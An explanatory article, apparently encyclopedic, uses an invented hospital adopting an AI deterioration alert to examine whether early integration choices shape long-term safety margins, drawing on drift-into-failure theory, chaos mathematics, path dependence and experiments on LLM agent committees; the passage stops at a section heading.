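# Sensitive dependence on early integration choices when organizations adopt AI

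## What early integration choices are and how they affect safety margins

Sensitive dependence on early integration choices is the idea that small decisions an organization makes when it first adopts an artificial intelligence (AI) system can greatly affect how safely the organization works years later. The term "sensitive dependence" comes from complexity theory, the study of systems whose many parts interact. It describes processes in which a slight difference at the start grows until the outcomes are unrelated. People who study technology and accidents disagree about whether organizations behave this way.

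An early integration choice is a decision an organization makes, before or soon after it first uses an AI system, about how to fit that system into its work. Examples include choosing a supplier and setting the score at which the system raises an alarm. The term excludes the decision to adopt AI and anything the supplier did while building the product.

Hospitals are convenient for studying such choices because many have recently made them. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports on a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. Of these, 81% used AI of some kind, 70% used it to predict which inpatients were at risk, and 73% used it to write clinical notes from recordings of consultations. Use of generative AI, which produces new text, rose from 32% of hospitals to 77% in a single year, so many hospitals must have been choosing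 suppliers and settings at about the same time.

### An invented hospital and its four choices

Aldermere General is a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 inpatients on any given day. Within 24 hours, 20 of them (2%) will deteriorate badly enough to need intensive care or die. The hospital's managers install an AI alert, a program that reads vital signs and laboratory results from the electronic record, calculates a risk score for each patient, and notifies staff when the score crosses a set threshold.

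The 2% is a round number and probably a little high. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) examined 362,926 stays on the seven campuses of the Yale New Haven system, and 4.6% included a transfer from a ward to intensive care or a death on a ward. The median stay lasted four days, so the daily rate was nearer 1%. *Predicting out of intensive care unit cardiopulmonary arrest or death* reports that a narrower set of emergencies occurred on 1.2% of patient-days at one large public hospital.

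Aldermere has a fairly close real counterpart at Stanford Hospital. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) studied an alert there that recalculated a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using 31 clinical measures. When the score reached 65, the alert notified the patient's nurse and physician together and prompted them to meet and go through a checklist. For patients right at that threshold, Gallo and colleagues estimated that the intervention cut emergency escalations (rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care, cardiac arrests) by 10.4 percentage points, with a wide confidence interval of 0.8 to 20.1. They found no significant effect on deaths. They tested the score, threshold, recipients and checklist as one package, so they could not say which part had helped, whereas Aldermere's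 managers have to choose the parts one at a time.

They choose the vendor first, and take the alert that comes with the hospital's electronic record because it requires no new contract or connection. Many real hospitals do the same. Richwine and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals using predictive AI had models from their record vendor, though many used other sources as well. ASTP (2025), the US government's health technology office, found predictive AI in 71% of all hospitals in 2024, but in 90% of those with the market-leading record system. The products differ in performance, but a manager comparing brochures would struggle to tell them apart because they all promise to spot patients who are getting worse. Edelson and colleagues compared two of them at settings where they caught about the same share of deteriorating patients (82% to 84%). eCART raised an alert in 20% of stays, while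 the index from Epic, the leading record vendor, did so in 33%. Edelson lists an affiliation with a company, AgileMD, as well as a university, so an independent replication of the ranking would be welcome.

Another early choice is the default threshold, the preset score at which the system raises an alert. Aldermere's stays at the preset 60 out of 100 because nobody on the project team has a reason to prefer 55 or 65, and anyone with the right login can change it later. Stanford, by contrast, checked the score against 6,232 of its own patients before settling on 65. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes a score built at a hospital in Wigan, England, on which 20 roughly matched the emergency threshold of the national scoring system. The team set its amber alert at 50 and its red alert at 80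 to limit the number of alarms. The research prototype in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* had a threshold of 0.72 that its developers had not derived from any data, and at that setting it flagged only 12.9% of the stays in which a patient deteriorated.

Aldermere sends the alerts to the bedside nurse, who already looks after the patient, so it needs no new post or budget line. According to *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, the hospital group Kaiser Permanente picked a threshold that produced 2.8 alerts per 100 patients a day and had specially trained nurses review them remotely. At Aldermere's size, that rate would produce 28 alerts a day. Who reviews the alerts may matter a good deal. *Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis* notes that tools of this kind have often failed to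 improve patient outcomes, and cites the Kaiser programme, with its dedicated surveillance teams, as an exception.

The last of the four decisions concerns the patient record. At Aldermere the software automatically files every alert in the chart, along with a short AI-written summary of the patient's condition. No nurse has to approve the text first, and anyone who later opens the chart will find it next to the nurse's own notes. Automatic filing saves a click, and a fuller chart seems safer. AI-written text is already common in real charts. Besides the 73% of hospitals that use AI for consultation notes, Richwine and colleagues found 34% using it for discharge summaries and 33% for nurse handoff summaries.

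On the day the alert goes live, none of these decisions has hurt anybody, and each had a sensible reason behind it.

### Safety margin

The safety margin is how much can still go wrong with the AI, or with the way people use it, before someone is harmed. The idea predates hospital AI. Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, picture a hospital as a point moving within a space that has an accident boundary on one side. Pressure to save money and effort pushes the point towards that boundary, and the risk of an accident rises as it gets closer. Nobody knows exactly where the boundary lies, because only accidents give unambiguous information about its position, so a hospital can lose most of its margin and look much as it did before. When events push a system past the limits of what it can handle, its performance may decline rapidly or collapse, a property that Woods (2018) calls brittleness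 in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*.

Since nobody can observe the distance directly, Aldermere needs indirect measures of it, such as the share of wrong or missed outputs that staff catch before harm results. Suppose that one day the alert flags 14 of 20 deteriorating patients, and nurses on their ordinary rounds notice 5 of the other 6 in time. The share is 83%. If three years later the nurses make fewer rounds because the alert is there, and notice only 3 of the 6 missed patients, the share drops to 50%. The software is the same, but the margin depends as much on the ward's habits as on the model.

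False alarms that might lead to unnecessary treatment also belong in the count, as do errors in the AI-written summaries. Keeping the raw numbers beside the percentage helps, because catching 5 of 6 errors leaves one patient exposed while catching 10 of 12 leaves two. The number of misses can also be much larger than six. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* reports that common early warning scores often detect under 25% of events, with wide variation between institutions. At 25%, Aldermere's alert would flag 5 patients and leave 15 to the nurses.

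Probably few hospitals could state this figure for themselves. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that in 2024, among hospitals using such models, 70.7% evaluated the accuracy of most or all of them and 58.1% evaluated and monitored them after installation. A hospital could pass these checks on the model without knowing how many of the model's errors its nurses intercept. Staff may not notice a poor model either. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge from them how a model performs over a whole population. According to the review, hundreds of US hospitals ran Epic's sepsis model before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers did evaluate it, across 38,455 hospitalizations, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its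 alerts were false.

Aldermere's other measure is how long a ward can work safely without the system. On the alert's first day, the ward can work without it indefinitely, since it did so the day before. After that, the time can stay the same or get shorter.

Outages of hospital record systems provide some evidence on this. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a planned outage of about 90 minutes at a hospital with 1,936 inpatients. Staff had backup programs for looking up records and prescribing. They issued 22 prescriptions, which took an average of just under 19 minutes each to carry out. This was an easy test because the outage began at two in the morning and every department had advance notice. In a harder test, the Iberian blackout of April 2025, Portuguese hospitals lost access to records, digital prescribing and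 imaging within minutes, according to *When the lights went out*, and many went back to paper without adequate preparation.

The choice of vendor matters here too, because Aldermere's alert runs inside the record system and one failure removes both. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology* notes that an outage switches off electronic safeguards such as automated verification and decision support just when staff are copying information by hand and making more mistakes. Twenty years earlier, Cook and Rasmussen argued more generally that information technology connects the parts of a hospital, so a problem in one place spreads further.

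### Feedback that amplifies and feedback that damps

How a safety margin changes after the first day depends partly on feedback, a loop in which the effects of a change act back on the thing that changed. Maruyama (1963), in *The Second Cybernetics*, distinguished two kinds. Damping feedback works against a change. When a room cools, the thermostat turns the heating on and the room warms up again. Amplifying feedback adds to a change. With compound interest, for example, interest increases the balance, and the larger balance earns more interest.

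Amplifying feedback alone does not make similar starting points lead to very different outcomes. If one bank account starts with $100 and another with $101, and both earn 5% a year, the dollar gap grows from $1 to about $11.50 after fifty years, but the second account is still only 1% larger.

Both kinds of loop occur on hospital wards. The review *The impact of wearable continuous vital sign monitoring on deterioration detection* describes a team that examined its alarm data every few days, asked clinical managers whether wider limits would still be safe, and adjusted the limits. Alarms fell from 11.41 to 2.01 per patient per day. This loop works like a thermostat, because too many alarms prompt an adjustment that reduces them. But in another trial, two patients withdrew because of false alarms even though a clinical fellow visited the wards daily to tune the system.

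The amplifying loop also starts with false alarms. They interrupt work and erode trust, as Joshi and colleagues describe, and clinicians begin to discount alerts or respond late. At Aldermere, nurses who no longer trust the alert could stop reporting which alarms were wrong. Nobody would then have the evidence to retune it, so the false alarms would continue and trust would fall further. Whether a bad threshold gets corrected or gets worse may therefore depend on whether anyone collects the complaints.

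### The question

A second hospital, invented like Aldermere, has the same patients, staff and software. Its managers set the threshold at 65 instead of 60 and send each alert to a physician as well as the nurse. After five years, do the two hospitals' safety margins differ slightly, greatly or not at all? If Aldermere's margin is smaller, can it catch up by adopting the second hospital's choices late?

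Organizations can often undo a choice, but at some expense. In an interview with AHRQ PSNet, the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel recalled Danish health managers who bought an expensive system, expecting doctors to dictate their own records, and dismissed nearly all the secretaries. The system did not work as it should, and about two years later the managers had to rehire many of them.

The question about the twins has three main answers. One, from complexity theory, is that a small difference at the start can decide how much margin remains, because it may grow unnoticed through ordinary work. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls this process drift into failure. Scholars of path dependence, the study of how earlier events narrow later options, answer that the first choices persist because every year of use makes them more worth repeating, until they are too hard for the hospital to abandon,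 a state called lock-in. Others hold that most early choices are correctable, since people notice bad results and change the setting, the reviewer or the supplier, so the twins will end up with much the same margin.

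## The view that small beginnings can decide the outcome

Sidney Dekker developed the idea of drift into failure to explain accidents in organizations where nobody seemed to have done anything outrageous. *Drifting into failure* (Dekker, 2013) describes a slow slide towards disaster through many small, everyday decisions that each looked normal to the people who made them. It lists five features of drift. Organizations compete for scarce resources, so they are always under pressure to save. They change in small steps. They depend sensitively on initial conditions. Their technology is unruly, meaning it behaves in use in ways its designers did not predict. Finally, the bodies that should keep them safe, such as regulators and safety committees, can add to the drift, for instance by adopting the organization's view of what is risky.

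Sensitive dependence is the feature that bears most directly on Aldermere's four choices. Dekker argues that nobody can see the whole organization, so people respond to what they can see from where they work. Someone can change a rule or a setting in one part of the organization for a good reason, notice no ill effects, and regard the change as "no big deal". Other people then adjust their work to the change, and still others adjust to them. As the effects spread, the organization may amplify or suppress them. Dekker claims only that some small changes matter a great deal, and that the person making a change usually cannot tell whether it will be one of them.

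At Aldermere, the project team knows that alerts go to the bedside nurse, but it may not know that the night shift is one nurse short, or that the manager who plans next year's rounds will count the alert as a replacement for some of them. Dekker adds that managers can easily find out how much time or money a change saved but have no comparable figure for how much it reduced safety, so the change looks like a pure gain as long as no accident happens.

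### Dekker's examples

One of Dekker's examples is the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry in 2003, killing its seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the wing. Foam had come off on earlier flights too. Citing the accident board, Dekker points to a decision to reclassify foam loss from a flight safety issue to a maintenance issue. The change would have looked like paperwork, but it probably affected what happened each time foam came off, because a flight safety issue can stop the next launch, while people generally respond to a maintenance issue by repairing the vehicle.

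Another example comes from finance. In 2000 David Li published a formula, the Gaussian copula, for estimating how likely two pools of loans are to default together. The formula uses each pool's chance of default and a single number for how closely the two are correlated. Suppose each pool has a 10% chance of defaulting within a year. If the pools are unrelated, the chance that both default is 1%. If they always default together, it is 10%, and an investor who assumes they are unrelated underestimates the risk tenfold. According to Dekker, banks, rating agencies and regulators adopted the formula because everyone else was using it, and they stopped looking at the quality of the loans. When house prices stopped rising, the loans defaulted together.

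The copula formula supports Dekker's point less well than the shuttle does. He calls it the trigger of a recession, but his account also includes easy credit and fund managers who earned fees on loans without bearing the losses. The formula spread because firms that didn't use it risked falling behind, the kind of self-reinforcement that scholars of path dependence study. He doesn't show that a slightly different formula in 2000 would have led to a different result.

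The crash of Alaska Airlines flight 261 comes closest to an early integration choice. On 31 January 2000 the plane, an MD-83, crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. A long screw in the MD-83's tail, called the jackscrew, turns inside a nut to tilt the horizontal stabilizer, the small rear wing that controls whether the nose points up or down. The nut is softer than the screw and is designed to wear. On flight 261, about 90% of the nut's thread had worn away before the rest sheared off and the screw slipped through.

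The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, reviewed the original design papers. According to its *Safety Recommendation* (2001), the designers had assumed that the thread would always be intact and had made no provision for losing it. Nobody had formally considered during the design's official approval that the screw might come out of the nut. Engineers from Boeing, which had taken over the manufacturer, told the inquiry that the design relied on airlines to grease the screw and measure the wear, and acknowledged that the results could be catastrophic if airlines did not.

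Yet the airlines, the manufacturer and the regulator kept lengthening the maintenance intervals. Dekker (2011) traces the steps in *Systems Thinking 1.0 and Systems Thinking 2.0*. The manufacturer had first recommended greasing the screw every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval was 700 hours in 1985, 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991, 1,600 in 1994 and, at Alaska Airlines, about 2,550 in 1996. The airline's interval between wear checks rose from 5,000 hours in 1985 to about 9,550 in 1996. Each extension was a modest change from the previous interval. But a missed greasing that does little harm when the next is 350 hours away may do a lot when the next is 2,550 hours away.

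Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* traces the drift towards this accident to the first flights of the DC-9, the MD-83's predecessor, in 1965. His 2011 article distinguishes sensitive dependence from path dependence, as the complexity scholar Scott Page also does. It treats the lengthening intervals as path dependence and uses the original approval as its example of sensitive dependence on a small initial condition. In the 1960s the jackscrew was classed as a "structure" rather than a "system", so it did not have to go through a system safety analysis. Later models inherited the approval. Dekker concedes that the analysis might have missed the wear problem anyway.

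The early decision probably did not settle the outcome. The manufacturer delivered more than 2,300 aircraft in this family, so a great many planes flew with the same weakness. In 1984 airlines removed three badly worn nuts from DC-9s, and the manufacturer blamed poor greasing, but none of those planes had crashed. Since the early choice was the same, what people did afterwards must have made the difference. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* gives the official probable cause as excessive wear from insufficient greasing by the airline. The NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003) also discusses the loss of the thread as a single-point failure, one that can bring down an aircraft by itself. Because the approval left the plane with no backup, its safety depended on maintenance, which later decisions weakened.

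The manufacturer had expected the assembly to last 30,000 flight hours without any inspection for wear. Within a year airlines reported much faster wear, and the manufacturer made an early correction by recommending a check every 3,600 hours. In Dekker's terms, the organizations suppressed the first mistake for a while, then undid the correction by lengthening the time between checks.

Aldermere could repeat this pattern. Suppose its managers approve the alert on the assumption that nurses will keep making their rounds, but nobody writes this down. Two years later, a new manager cuts the rounds because the ward has an alert. Approving the alert was safe while the rounds continued, but someone who does not know about the assumption would think it safe to cut them.

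### What sensitive dependence means in mathematics

Dekker also calls sensitive dependence the butterfly effect, a name from chaos theory. The idea has an exact meaning in that field, narrower than its meaning in the aircraft story.

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz reran part of a computer weather simulation. He typed in numbers from a printout that showed three decimal places, although the computer had been calculating with six. The new run began almost exactly like the old one, then diverged until the two had nothing in common. The program contained no randomness, so the rounding alone had produced the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) traces the modern study of chaos to Lorenz's 1963 paper.

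A much simpler rule has the same property. Take a number x between 0 and 1, and calculate

x' = 4x(1 − x)

The answer then becomes the new x, and the calculation repeats. Starting from 0.2, the first answer is 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the second is 4 × 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.9216. The table compares this run with one that starts from 0.2001.

| Step | Run from 0.2000 | Run from 0.2001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
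| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.6400 | 0.6402 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 0.2890 | 0.2899 | 0.0009 |
| 5 | 0.5854 | 0.5815 | 0.0039 |
| 6 | 0.9708 | 0.9734 | 0.0026 |
| 8 | 0.4020 | 0.3708 | 0.0312 |
| 10 | 0.1478 | 0.2492 | 0.1013 |
| 13 | 0.0002 | 0.7434 | 0.7431 |

The gap between the two runs sometimes shrinks, as it does between steps 5 and 6, but on average it roughly doubles at each step. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so it takes about ten steps to grow from 0.0001 to 0.1. By step 13, one run is near the bottom of the range and the other is three-quarters of the way up.

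Measuring the start more precisely helps little. Making the starting error ten times smaller extends the prediction by only about three steps on average, because a factor of ten is a little over three doublings. (With a start of 0.20001, the gain happens to be five.) Predicting 20 steps further ahead would require measuring the start about a million times more precisely.

In general, the gap after t steps is about the starting gap multiplied by e^(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate of growth. Nearby runs separate if λ is above zero. For this rule, λ is about 0.69, which corresponds to doubling. The formula holds only while the gap is small, since two numbers between 0 and 1 cannot be more than 1 apart.

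Sensitive dependence, in the strict sense, means that tiny initial differences in a deterministic system grow exponentially until the outcomes are unrelated. Exponential growth alone is not enough, since the gap between the two bank accounts also grew exponentially. But in Lorenz's simulation and in the rule above, the values stay within limits. The rule stretches small gaps, then folds high values back among the low ones, so after enough steps nobody can tell from the results which run started higher.

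### Does the strict sense fit an organization?

In a deterministic system, the same state always leads to the same next state. A hospital does not work like that, or at least nobody could describe its state fully enough to find out. Patients arrive unpredictably, nurses fall ill and managers leave. Even if Aldermere and its twin had made identical choices, chance events would still have led them to different outcomes. To measure the threshold's effect, a researcher would need many hospitals on each side, so that the chance events averaged out.

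Measurement is also a problem. In the table, a difference in the fourth decimal place leads to very different values by step 13. On the day Aldermere's nurses caught 5 of the 6 missed patients, catching one more or one fewer would have changed the share from 83% to 100% or 67%. Nobody could observe a tiny difference growing exponentially in data that coarse.

Chaos is also primarily a property of mathematical models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that applying it to a real system requires assuming that the model represents the system faithfully. Meteorologists can at least check their equations against the next day's weather, but nobody has equations that describe a hospital ward.

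Chaos in the strict sense would not make a hospital's early integration choices especially important, and it would weaken the case for making them carefully. In a chaotic system, a small change at any time can have large effects later, so a nurse's sick day in the third year could matter as much as the threshold set on the first day. Managers would also gain little by choosing the threshold carefully, since they could not foresee which one would turn out better.

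Dekker's claim needs only the loose sense of sensitive dependence, in which a small early change may have a large later effect, at no particular rate. The encyclopedia retells an example from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. A workman on a roof drops a tile, which kills a man walking to his business. If the man had left home slightly earlier or later, he would have lived. The small difference in timing had an enormous effect without any exponential growth.

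In Dekker's examples, labeling the foam strikes and classifying the jackscrew took little effort, but each decision determined which checks applied. People could have found these decisions in the files and asked what depended on them. Some of Dekker's wording goes further than his examples, as when he writes of "infinitesimally small differences" in how a technology got started. Differences that small would not leave a record that people could find and question.

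The loose claim is hard to refute because its supporters can say that the organization amplified any small change that led to an accident and suppressed any that did not. After an accident, people can nearly always find some early decision to blame. According to *Drift Into Failure by Sidney Dekker*, a reader's notes on the book, Dekker accepts that drift is visible only in retrospect or from outside. The claim is useful to a hospital only with some evidence of when and how often organizations amplify small changes.

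### Measurements in projects and in groups of AI agents

Cheng and Van de Ven (1996), in *Learning the Innovation Journey*, tested whether the recorded events of two biomedical innovation projects followed regular, chaotic or random patterns. The teams' actions and outcomes looked chaotic in the first period of development and regular in the last, while events outside the projects looked random. If that is typical, small differences matter most at the beginning of a project. But the study covered only two projects, and tests for chaos work best on long, precise series. On short, noisy records, they can misclassify random patterns as chaotic. Cheng and Van de Ven also could not restart a project with one detail changed, as Lorenz accidentally did with his weather model.

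Researchers can make that comparison with groups of AI agents, programs that exchange messages and act on them. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, had committees of five language models, programs that generate text, debate policy questions for 20 rounds. In one set of tests, they removed all randomness, so that an exact repeat of a debate gave the same transcript. They then used 20 versions of each question that differed only in wording or layout. Across 12 questions, the committees' preferences generally moved apart during the debate, and the final recommendation often changed. When the models answered once without discussion, their decisions were often less sensitive to these differences in the question, which suggests that discussion amplified their effect.

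The growth was much slower than in the table, though. In a companion test on commercial AI services, the researchers repeated the same question word for word, and the services' slight variability created the initial difference. For one question, the growth rate was about 0.022 per round when all five members ran on the same model and 0.095 when the committee mixed different models. At those rates, a gap takes about 31 rounds to double with one model and 7 with mixed models, while the gap in the table doubles in one step. Over the 17 rounds covered by the estimate, it would grow to about 1.5 times its original size with one model and 5 times with mixed models. The rate fell for all four questions the researchers tried when they let members see only 3 earlier arguments instead of 15. Shimao and colleagues say their measurements do not prove chaos in the mathematical sense.

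Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, examined where such differences begin. A language model writes by scoring possible next fragments of text, and in this experiment it always used the one with the highest score. The researchers slightly altered the numbers inside the model just before it produced a fragment. The text changed soon afterwards in 604 of the 5,120 trials (12%) where the top two scores were nearly equal, and in none of the 2,560 trials where the top score was well ahead.

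They then followed 15 of the changed texts through the rest of the debate. All 15 left a lasting difference in the wording, but only 4 changed the committee's preferences or decision, and 3 ended in a different final decision. Since the researchers picked these cases and used a single small model, 3 in 15 is not an estimate of how often this would happen elsewhere. Still, the pattern resembles Dekker's "amplified or suppressed" more than it resembles the table, where almost any difference at the start would have grown. Most of the alterations did nothing, and nearly all of those that had an effect came when the decision was close.

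Other experiments have had similarly mixed results. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* that interaction between agents amplified some small changes and damped others, depending on the model and the change. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which 13 populations of AI agents and one of humans each did the same task in eight parallel "worlds" at each level of social influence. The groups' choices continued to differ from what members chose independently, but the divergence developed differently across models and worlds.

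*Chaos in reason* (2026) compares runs of a single model from almost identical starts. The runs stay together until one produces a different fragment of text, and then they separate abruptly. Because text changes in whole fragments, the growth rate of the difference cannot be estimated robustly. A hospital would be far harder to measure than a program that researchers can restart at will, so these experiments offer little hope of establishing the strict sense for hospitals. They do make the loose sense more plausible, by showing that a group can turn a trivial difference into a different decision. But experiments on AI agents cannot show how often people in a hospital would catch such a difference before it changed a decision.

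### Dekker's advice

In his 2013 chapter, Dekker recommends that managers treat small steps as small experiments. Because the steps are small, people are less defensive when someone questions them, and the steps may be easy to reverse. Aldermere, for example, could agree on what would count as trouble, then try automatic filing on one ward for a month before extending it to the others.

Dekker also advises managers to bring in people from other workplaces, because insiders stop noticing what they have grown used to. A nurse from another hospital might ask why nobody approves the summaries before they enter the chart. He wants organizations to keep a diversity of views, including people with the credibility and courage to say "no" when everybody else says "yes". But he warns that even outsiders such as regulators can come to see risk the same way as the organizations they oversee, and then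 their second opinion adds little.

This advice works only if small steps stay reversible for long enough. In a strictly chaotic system they would not. Correcting the second run by 0.0001 at step 10 would achieve almost nothing, because by then the gap is a thousand times larger. Choices are easier to reverse in a hospital, though timing still matters. Aldermere can switch off automatic filing after a month and lose very little, but after three years other departments may have built routines around the summaries, and changing the setting back would not undo those.

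## The view that choices persist because they reinforce themselves

Dekker does not explain why an organization amplifies some small choices and suppresses others. One explanation from path dependence research is self-reinforcement. Making a choice raises the benefit of making it again, which can eventually lead to lock-in.

Railway track is an example. On more than half of the world's railway routes, the gauge, or distance between the rails, is 4 feet 8½ inches. According to the economic historian Douglas Puffert, the railway pioneer George Stephenson had worked with that gauge on coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it. Engineers have usually thought a broader gauge would be better. But trains could run between neighbouring lines only if the gauges matched, so builders nearly always copied the gauge of existing lines, and each line they added gave later builders another reason to do the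 same.

In the 1980s the economist Paul David named three conditions for this kind of persistence. First, the parts of the system depend on each other, as train wheels and track do, so nobody can replace one without the other. Second, the technique becomes more useful as more people use it, which economists call increasing returns. Third, the investment is hard to reverse, because equipment lasts a long time and people cannot easily transfer their skills. The first two conditions make gradual change impractical, and the third makes any change expensive.

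Aldermere's choice of vendor meets all three conditions to some degree. The alert reads from the record system and writes back to it. Each ward that adopts the alert makes it easier to move trained nurses between wards, and the hospital cannot resell the training. The alert threshold meets the conditions less well. Changing it from 60 to 65 takes a minute and doesn't break the rest of the system. The change would be harder only if the hospital had made other things depend on the number, such as a staffing plan based on a certain number of alerts per shift.

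David's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. He argued that typing schools and manuals first taught eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY machines. Offices then bought those machines because they could hire people who knew how to use them, and learners chose QWERTY because offices had it. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis dispute that this left typists with a worse keyboard.

### Arthur's model on hospital wards

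The economist W. Brian Arthur built a model in which the chance order in which early adopters arrive can decide which of two technologies wins. Adopters choose one at a time. Some prefer technology A and others prefer B, but each also gains from choosing what earlier adopters chose.

Suppose hospital wards are choosing between two alert tools, A and B. Each ward values the tool it prefers at 70 points and the other at 50. Each ward already using a tool adds 2 points to that tool's value for the next ward. The table shows which tool a ward that prefers B would choose.

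| Wards using A | Wards using B | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 60 | 80 | B |
| 12 | 4 | 74 | 78 | B |
| 15 | 5 | 80 | 80 | Either |
| 16 | 5 | 82 | 80 | A |

Once A leads by more than 10 wards, even the wards that prefer B choose A. Every new ward then adds to the lead, so B never catches up.

Until one tool has such a lead, which tool is ahead depends on chance. If half the wards prefer each tool and they arrive in random order, the lead moves up or down by one each time, and it takes 121 wards on average for either tool to get 11 ahead. If Aldermere had 40 wards, the chance of either tool getting that far ahead before they had all chosen would be only about 16%. With these numbers, the model suits a large region better than a single hospital.

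If wards preferred one tool by only 4 points, a lead of 3 would be enough to outweigh that preference, and one tool would reach that lead after nine wards on average. Managers have weak preferences when two products look alike in the brochures, so chance has the most influence when the choice seems not to matter.

Arthur also showed how everyone could end up with the worse technology. In his example, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adoptions. Technology B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, while B would have been worth 31 with as many adoptions. Nobody chooses B, though, because without users it is still worth only 4. As Puffert explains, the example assumes that adopters look only at how many people have chosen each technology, and that no supplier owns or promotes either one. The second assumption fits hospital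 software poorly, since a vendor with a promising product could offer the first customers a discount.

### The urn

Arthur's wards end up with one winner, but self-reinforcement can also be weaker. In the Pólya urn model, an urn starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

The chance of drawing three reds in a row at the start is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The urn then holds four red balls and one blue, and the expected long-run share of red has risen from 1/2 to 4/5. The expected long-run share always equals the current share because the possible shares after the next draw average to the current one. From 4 reds in 5, the share rises to 5 in 6 with probability 4/5 and falls to 4 in 6 with probability 1/5, which averages to 4/5.

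Three reds in a row have much less effect later on. If the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour, they raise the expected share of red only from 50% to 51.5%. Managers who think their hospital resembles the urn therefore have a better reason to choose carefully at the start than managers who think it is chaotic.

Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, points out that the order of draws in this urn does not matter. Drawing three reds and then a blue has a probability of 1/20, as does drawing a blue and then three reds. Both leave four red balls and two blue, so the odds for later draws are the same. Page argues that order matters only when the effects of a choice grow or fade with time, for instance because people form habits around it. At Aldermere, it would then matter how long the summaries had been going into the chart, as well as how many wards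 used them.

Page also describes an urn in which each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, so the shares drift back towards half and half whatever the first draws are. A hospital has both kinds of feedback, since familiarity makes staff want to keep an alert and false alarms make them want to change it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes two scenarios of gradual, AI-driven catastrophe for including feedback that reinforces the risks but none that would slow them. The same criticism would apply to an account of Aldermere that listed only the reasons for keeping the alert.

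### How an organization gets locked in

Arthur's adopters are buyers in a market who can't give each other orders, whereas a hospital's chief executive can tell every ward to switch. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch therefore adapted the theory to organizations in *Organizational Path Dependence* (2009) and divided the process into three stages.

During preformation, the organization has many options, although its habits and culture already favour some of them. A decision then begins to reinforce itself, usually without anyone intending it. During formation, one way of working becomes more common and the alternatives become harder to adopt, but people can still choose them. At lock-in, the organization keeps working the same way even when a better way is available.

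The decision that starts the process can be large and deliberate. Sydow and colleagues give the example of the VHS videocassette, which defeated Sony's rival format after the manufacturer Matsushita made an agreement with the big Hollywood studios. They treat lock-in inside organizations as a matter of degree and compare it to a corridor in which people still have some room to move. For example, a nurse at Aldermere might read the alert before or after seeing the patient, but the staffing plan assumes that the alert is always on.

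Sydow and colleagues describe four mechanisms that can drive an organization towards lock-in. One is coordination, where a rule becomes more useful as more people follow it. If all of Aldermere's wards call for help at the same score, a nurse covering an unfamiliar ward knows what her colleagues will do, and a ward with its own rule causes confusion. Another is complementarity, where practices are more useful together than apart. If the alert files its summaries in the chart and the handover sheet draws on them, replacing either one loses the benefit of using them together.

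Learning also reinforces a choice, because people get faster and more accurate with the tool they have. After two years, Aldermere's nurses might know which kinds of patient tend to set off false alarms, and they would have to relearn this with a different product. Finally, people adapt to what they expect others to do, because they want to be on the winning side or fear looking out of step. A hospital may buy the alert that its neighbours seem about to buy, while the neighbours reason the same way.

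Sydow and colleagues exclude several things that people often call path dependence. Money already spent is not enough to establish it, since every investment would then qualify. Two parts that fit together may be difficult to separate, but without self-reinforcement the difficulty does not keep growing. Sydow and colleagues also exclude chains in which one event causes the next and no pattern repeats. Some of Dekker's examples look more like these chains. Reclassifying the shuttle's foam loss probably changed how people handled later foam strikes, but Dekker does not show that each use of the new category made it more attractive to use again.

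In their view, to establish lock-in a researcher must identify a better alternative that the organization cannot adopt, the mechanism that prevents it, and the event that started the process. If Aldermere's threshold is still 60 after five years, that alone does not establish lock-in, because perhaps nobody ever wanted a different number. Their evidence comes from published cases, such as newspapers that stuck to their rules for producing a printed paper and could not exploit opportunities online. These cases make lock-in within organizations plausible, but they are weak evidence of how common it is, since researchers tend to study the organizations that got stuck.

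The management scholars Vergne and Durand define path dependence more strictly. They require that a process be contingent, meaning that chance could have sent it another way, and that it reinforce itself. Together these must cause lock-in unless an outside shock intervenes. Aldermere's choice of vendor may not have been contingent, because most managers in the same position would probably have taken the record vendor's alert too. Under this definition, the choice could be very hard to reverse without being path-dependent.

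### Page's objection

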